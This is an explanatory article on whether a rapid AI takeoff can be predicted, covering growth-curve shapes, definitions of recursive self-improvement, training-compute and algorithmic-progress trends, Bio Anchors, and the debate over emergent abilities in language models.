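# Can a Rapid AI Takeoff Be Predicted, and Why Are Its Dates So Uncertain?

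## What takeoff, thresholds and inflection points mean

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that help more. A threshold is the level of capability, or the strength of that feedback, beyond which progress should speed up. The idea of a takeoff dates to 1965 and was pure speculation until recently. AI companies now use their own models in research, and outsiders have begun to measure the effect.

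Some of the trends are steady and well measured. The computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Yet the dates people derive from such trends lie decades apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, gave a median of 2043 for AI that can do practically all cognitive work. An older model gave 2053 under the same assumptions about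 how much computation such an AI would need.

The forecasts are spread out partly because they were made at different times and partly because they predict different milestones. But people also disagree when they look at the same evidence in the same month. In November 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the popular benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing.

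Forecasters mostly extrapolate one of three quantities. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the hardware. The time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

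Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index, AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could find no clear account of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps) and that Epoch's depends more on mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills that matter most to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

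### Whether, how fast and when

Whether a takeoff will happen, how fast it would go and when it would start are separate questions, and someone can have a view on one without having a useful answer to the others. In a note for METR, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, but they give no date for it.

An AI milestone could arrive on its predicted date without any further acceleration in progress. One of the methods that Lifland and colleagues use extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and still predicts the Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2027.

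Davidson's Open Philanthropy report estimates the takeoff's speed and date separately. It puts the length at about three years and the end in 2043. The takeoff could start ten years later and still last three years. But speed and date are not fully independent. In his model, if very capable AI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the takeoff also tends to be shorter. One reason is that the total effective compute required limits the gap between weaker and stronger AI. Another is that developers could still raise their spending a lot while crossing that gap.

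### Fast from where to where

Takeoff speed is the time between two capability levels, so a figure for it means little unless the levels are specified. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts at a lower level, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the changes needed and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, while AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%.

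The estimated length of takeoff depends heavily on which span is measured. Davidson's best guess for his own span is three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. For a span close to Bostrom's, his best guess is less than one year. A reader who saw the two figures in separate articles could easily mistake them for a disagreement, but both are Davidson's and come from the same framework.

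In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world economic output rather than AI tasks. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it: takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in modern economic history. The test is attractive because statisticians already measure output. But Davidson points out a drawback of growth-based definitions in general: AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere hold GDP back. Christiano's test might therefore remain undecided for years after a takeoff inside the laboratories.

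### Four shapes of growth

A speed estimate also depends on what kind of curve the forecaster has in mind. Suppose that four quantities all start at 100 and all reach 120 after one year:

| Year | Linear: adds 20 a year | Exponential: grows 20% a year | Superexponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last | Logistic: ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
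| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 | 143 |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 | 170 |
| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 | 201 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 | 236 |
| 10 | 300 | 619 | no value | 463 |
| 20 | 500 | 3,834 | no value | 870 |

After two years the four values lie between 140 and 150, a range that a modest measurement error would cover. The exponential always doubles every 3.8 years. The logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling, stays within 2% of the exponential for three years and later falls far behind. The superexponential takes 3 years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Those intervals add up to 6 years, so the formula reaches infinity at year 6 and gives no meaningful values after that.

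*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the mathematics behind this. In the standard equation for a feedback loop, dA/dt = kAᵖ, the growth of a capability A depends on A itself. An exponent p of 0 gives linear growth, and an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth. Any exponent above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date. If f(A) is the growth rate, the time until that date is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity, which adds up the time each small gain takes. The superexponential column in the table has p = 2, k = 1/600 and a starting value of 100, so it reaches infinity after 600/100, or 6, years.

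For some functions, the sum of the doubling times never converges. If A grows at the rate A log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential and its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it does not reach infinity at any finite date. So evidence of superexponential growth is not by itself evidence of a blow-up date. These functions occupy a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that blows up, and the form of the standard equation excludes them.

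### What people call an inflection point

Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve changes from speeding up to slowing down. The logistic column reaches this point at half its ceiling, between years 10 and 11. A pure exponential has no inflection point because it keeps getting steeper.

People still see a "knee" in exponential curves, but its position depends on the chart's axes, so a claim that AI has reached "the knee of the exponential" is about how the chart is drawn. On a square chart covering 20 years, the curve for the exponential column reaches a 45-degree slope at around year 13. On a 40-year chart with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, the same curve seems to turn at around year 29. On a logarithmic axis, it is a straight line with no knee.

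In AI forecasting the phrase "inflection point" covers at least four different events. A slowdown towards a ceiling is the strict sense, and in ordinary talk about AI perhaps the rarest. Far more often people mean a break in the growth rate, usually upwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) has a clear example. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started to run code, and climbed more steeply in 2026; Anthropic calls both changes inflection points. (It also warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.)

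Breaks of this kind can be tested statistically. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits straight-line, hyperbolic and other trends to four capability metrics and compares how well each trend predicts data not used to fit it. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics. The break that has moved most forecasts is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as quoted in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. A rate that has doubled once may also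 stay at its new level rather than keep rising.

Others use "inflection point" for the crossing of a capability level, such as the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher. This doesn't imply that progress will then speed up, which is a separate hypothesis. It is also hard to locate the level on a measured trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The update says it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite one would.

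Finally, the blow-up date is when the formula reaches infinity, which some writers call the singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The sensible reading is that something outside the formula must take over before then. In the table, the real quantity has to leave the superexponential curve before year 6, but the formula can't be used to tell whether it leaves at 300 or at 300 million.

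### From Good to the takeoff debate

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the cycle of improvement.

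Later writers tried to say how strong the loop would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about a "seed AI" able to understand and modify itself, asked in 2013 how much better a mind becomes when it spends its intelligence on improving minds. He called this a question of returns. The economist Robin Hanson argued from growth rates. In 2008 he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 15 years and suggested that machine intelligence could cut that to between a week and a month. Christiano's 2018 test came out of the same argument.

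*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an essay from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, sorts these positions by whether they predict an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity, both or neither. It uses "discontinuity" for a very large and sudden jump that does not come from self-improvement, such as when adding one last component makes the rest of a system work. On the essay's reading, Yudkowsky expects both, with no significant doublings of the economy in between and one or a few systems far ahead of the rest. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion without a discontinuity, with growth passing through complete doublings of around a year and many comparable systems sharing the capability. Hanson expects a switch to a new exponential with a doubling time of weeks to months, which the essay counts as neither. This would still be an enormous takeoff, although growth would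 not keep accelerating after the switch.

In this debate, "slow" has always described the pace of a takeoff, not how late it comes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, who gave "slow takeoff" its standard definition, said in November 2026 that AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon.

### The dispute over "recursive self-improvement"

Good's loop is now usually called "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that Yudkowsky popularised and may have coined. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham find that people use it in incompatible senses. Everyone means some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for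 a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Clark has elsewhere also allowed a "prosaic" version, in which AI laboratories merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous about what improves what. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" sense, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build better AIs, from a "hard" sense, in which an AI redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that the field uses the same vocabulary for fundamentally different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

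Whether Anthropic had reached recursive self-improvement in the autumn of 2026 depends on the definition. Its pace of progress had roughly doubled, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and The Indian Express reports that human researchers remained in control. Recursive self-improvement was therefore under way in Karpathy's sense but had not been reached in Favaro and Clark's. In Lambert's sense, the answer depends on the strength of the feedback. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, published before METR's assessment, put that strength below the required level but rising.

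Whitfill and Cunningham have therefore given up "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They and their co-authors ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. "Intelligence explosion" also has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* applies it to progress that comes close to vertical over a large range. Lifland and colleagues announce an intelligence explosion for 2027 in the subtitle of their forecast, but they mainly estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

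## What growth in training compute can predict

An old way to forecast when a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive starts from compute, the input that outsiders can count most easily. The forecaster measures the yearly growth of compute in the largest training runs and multiplies it by the yearly gain from better algorithms and data to get the growth of effective compute. The forecaster then assumes how much effective compute the milestone needs and calculates when the trend will reach that amount. If the milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute of current models, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the forecast is four years.

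The data on training compute were good, at least until recently. The data on algorithms are poor, and there is hardly any evidence on how much compute an AI milestone needs.

### What ten times more compute buys

The method relies on a regularity called a scaling law. As developers train larger models on more text, the models' prediction error falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + aC^(−α)

L is the loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of a text. C is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a scales the rest of the loss, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

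Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used 1.9 for E when they fitted such curves to small language models. Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible part of the loss is now 0.5 and α is 0.15. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, so the loss falls from 2.40 to 2.25. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.15. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss. Halving the reducible part takes about a hundred times as much compute.

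The equation has no term for what a model can do, so forecasters must also convert compute into some measure of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 90% to 95%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated that, with the algorithms held fixed, ten times more compute makes METR's time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

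The same increase in compute can therefore make capabilities appear to level off on one scale and grow exponentially on the other. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) regard converting compute growth into capability growth as the hard part of the forecast. They think that if compute keeps growing exponentially, frontier capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between.

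Training compute has nonetheless been a good predictor of which models perform best. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. But their data end in March 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were still new.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same central rate and calculates that, if that rate held until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than at the time of the report.

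Nobody outside the companies can check whether the trend still holds for the newest closed models. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run on trend would by then have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders also don't know how the companies divide their compute between the initial training on text and the later training that teaches models to reason and act. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI opinion piece, says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate its growth. These gaps make forecast dates less certain because a forecast starts from an estimate of the compute used by today's models. If compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the forecast date by a year.

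The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the required compute halves every 8.4 months. The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and arrived at a figure in between.

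| Estimate | Central figure, per year | Range, per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | 1.5–64× (on updated data) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Progress measured by time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training |
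| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× | Catching up with a level already reached |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much more capability the leading developers get from the compute they have. Catch-up progress can be faster because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch's author cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

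Mertens and colleagues found both kinds of progress in the data they collected. Improvements shared across the industry multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat more than threefold a year. The compute needed for a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers over the period they studied, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. A takeoff forecast depends on the frontier rate, so multiplying 5× growth in compute by MIRI's 60× would be a mistake.

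The catch-up figures are also noisy. MIRI's method draws a line through the most compute-efficient models at each capability level. The line implied progress of 30,000× a year at one level and 2× at the next, where it ran through only two models. A weighted average of the levels gives 57× and the median gives 16×. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models that used a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44× and did not change the median. The critic conceded the point but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because reasoning models shift some compute from training to use.

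A deeper problem is that some algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with important innovations removed, and found that all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total. But the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, their results account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

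If this is right, the two factors in effective compute are not independent. Part of the progress that earlier studies attributed to new ideas would have come from a few old ideas that helped more as compute grew, and that part would shrink if compute stopped growing. But the experiments used tiny models, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch's author also attributes much of the progress to better training data, since capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

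To get a single working growth rate, Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5× a year from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms. They round the product, about 11×, down to 10× a year. Multiplying Epoch's 5× for training compute by its author's 10× for software would give 50×.

### Bio Anchors and the missing requirement

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute an AI milestone needs. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such system existed to measure, so Cotra used the human brain and its history as reference points, or anchors.

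The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds, it comes to 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans, about 10^41 operations. Four anchors fall between these. One uses the information in the genome as a guide to the model's size. The other three assume an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and differ in how long each training example takes, from moments to years. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low.

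Adding projections for spending, chip prices and algorithms gave a median of around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, and an Epoch writer guesses that it is now in the 2030s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why the forecast date moved earlier. It concludes that the basic idea held up well, because AI did improve mainly through compute and effective compute was a workable unit for the other improvements. Cotra's projections for spending and for computation per dollar were also close. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that the compute requirement would halve roughly every two and a half years, which means efficiency would grow by about 32% a year. A passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the growth at 200% a year. Over six years, efficiency would multiply by about 5 at the first rate and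 by 729 at the second, so even a forecaster who had every anchor right would have underestimated the efficiency gain by more than a factor of a hundred.

The choice of anchor matters even more. From 10^24 to 10^41 is a span of 17 factors of ten, and each one costs a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Even a much more confident forecaster is left with a wide range of dates. Suppose the milestone needs between a thousand and a billion times the effective compute of today's models, a range of six factors of ten. The waiting time in years is the logarithm of the required multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

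| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to 1,000 times today's level | Years to 1 billion times | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| 10× | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 50× | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

If training compute grows tenfold a year, uncertainty spanning six factors of ten in the compute needed for a milestone becomes a six-year range in its date. The faster training compute grows, the narrower the range. Better measurements of chips or training runs would not narrow it, because the uncertainty is about how much compute the milestone requires.

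A slowdown in compute growth partway through delays the late end of the range more than the early end. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year for three years and threefold a year after that, the early end stays at three years, while the late end moves from nine years to almost sixteen.

### Chips, power and money

Such a slowdown is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending. Epoch's dashboard shows the cost of frontier training runs rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, which together roughly account for the 5× annual growth in compute. If costs kept rising 3.5× a year, the successor to a $1 billion training run would cost $150 billion four years later.

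The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after roughly 6× in 2023. If training runs grow 5× a year, the largest run's share of new chips doubles every year. The leading developers can sustain this for a while because others still hold much of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Once the leading developers hold a much larger share, which could happen within a few years according to the article, their growth will depend on total chip production. AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

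Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. If this trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6× unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

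Power and construction also limit each site. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is 2.5 times as much after 14 months. Training compute is growing much faster than that, although developers can spread a training run over several sites. Despite these limits, Epoch thinks the main trends are likely to continue through 2030.

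Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, calculated how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. In their model, the time horizon grows as a power of effective compute, and algorithms improve because developers spend compute on experiments. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement of algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. If the model also includes human researchers as an input to algorithmic progress, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead.

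They tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in algorithms. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, levelling off somewhat at the top. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The forecast used OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period, as in the example above. Adding the levelling off to the model increased the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

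### Why inputs cannot reveal a threshold

These forecasts all assume that a given increase in inputs will keep producing about as much progress as it did before. At a threshold, that relationship changes, but the growth rate of compute might not. Compute growth depends on budgets, chip factories and power supplies, and it could be 5× a year both before and after AI research began to speed itself up.

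AI progress has already sped up, on a smaller scale than a rapid takeoff, without the change showing in the trend for training compute. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch fits a single trend to training compute from 2020 onwards, with growth of 5× a year.

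The scaling law describes a smooth fall in average error, but it doesn't specify the loss at which a model becomes able to do useful research. Whether particular abilities appear suddenly as the error falls is a separate dispute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge a stronger restriction in their model. They assume that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress and that researchers, human or artificial, do not. This assumption rules out a takeoff driven by automated researchers, so their forecast is valid only until one begins.

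Algorithmic progress is the one input that should respond to research feedback, because AI that speeds up research would speed up the search for better algorithms. It is also the worst-measured input. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become a ninefold one, which is still within every range in the table of estimates above.

The same uncertainty affects models of the feedback itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with compute and human labour held fixed. It kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

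## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A smooth rise in training compute can cause a sudden rise in models' success at long tasks, because a long task fails if any one of its steps fails. Whether forecasters can predict the jump depends mostly on whether existing models ever succeed at the task. The trend is often easy to extend if some do, but there is no trend if they all score zero, and methods for predicting the jump anyway have so far worked only on a handful of benchmarks.

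### Emergent abilities and the scoring critique

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's examples, scores stay near chance over a wide range of training compute and then climb steeply. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 still scored at chance at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so greater scale had been enough.

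Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how the tests are scored. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose it gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the model's score is about p^L. As p improves gradually, this score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

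Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance; earlier tests had too few questions to detect these models' rare correct answers. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict pass mark.

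Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw the loss improve while the scores stayed flat. But they considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since the model gets credit only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how close the model's probabilities are to the right answer, its jumps disappeared.

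### What happens over a hundred steps

The same formula describes an AI agent that has to get every step of a long task right. On a 100-step task, a per-step reliability of 95% gives a success rate of about 0.6%. At 99% the success rate is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. In the table below, the error rate halves from each row to the next, as it might under steady progress:

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
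|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 0.0003% |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 0.16% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
| 0.08% | 99% | 92% | 46% |

Three halvings raise the chance of completing the 100-step task from almost zero to better than even. By then, the chance of completing the 1,000-step task has barely changed. It rises in the same way a little over three halvings later.

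The steady progress that a finer metric would show doesn't help someone who needs the whole task done. Suppose that checking a result takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task by hand. At a 0.6% success rate, a user has to check about 169 results to find a good one, which takes 17 times as long as doing the task. At 37% the checking takes 27% as long as the task, and at 90% it takes 11%. The AI starts to save time at a success rate of 10%, which on a 100-step task means a per-step reliability of about 97.7%. After the per-step error rate halves a few more times, the AI saves most of the time the task would take by hand. The jump in usefulness is therefore real even if the underlying skill improves smoothly.

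Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If an agent's errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks, it will complete the easy ones early, and its average success rate will rise more gradually than in the table. Repairing half of its mistakes also helps an agent as much as halving its error rate.

Someone who can measure the error rate per step can estimate when the jump will come, because a 50% success rate requires an error rate of about 0.7 divided by the number of steps. Counting only finished tasks gives much less warning. An agent with a 0.6% success rate has a 55% chance of completing none of the tasks in a 100-task test and so getting the same score as an agent with no ability.

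### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models cannot have them. Others have since found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models scored on two multiple-choice benchmarks, C-Eval and the 57-subject MMLU, as they trained. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level.

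*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions one of the rules that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps. The rule requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be about 100 times the typical difference between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a ratio of only 8.5, although the rise to 90% is obviously a leap. This criticism does not affect the 92% figure, because that figure comes from a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities.

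*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained models to do addition, using different random seeds, which set the arbitrary starting conditions of a run. It then tested whether the models could add numbers of other lengths. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. Two runs of the same size can therefore differ in whether they learn the ability, and a forecaster who sees one run per size may mistake luck for an effect of scale. Training a frontier model dozens of times to measure how much luck matters would be too expensive.

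The work of 2025 and 2026 has therefore settled less than either side first claimed. Strict scoring creates some apparent jumps, but it doesn't explain all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump still appears when researchers change the metric, the prompt and the slice of data tested, and if there is also evidence of a mechanism inside the model. A finer measure can show forecasters the gradual improvement behind a jump that strict scoring created, but it may be just as flat before a jump that scoring doesn't explain.

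### Attempts to predict the jump

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to handle jumps with a more flexible curve. An ordinary scaling law is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Theirs can bend. With a single bend, or "break", it is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

where y is the error, x is the scale of the model or its training, d is the location of the break, c is the change in slope there and f sets how gradual the break is. The inputs are results at smaller scales, and the test is how well the fitted curve predicts the larger ones. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. No rival formula won more than 14% of either group. Some of the predictions reached more than ten times beyond the largest scale used in the fit.

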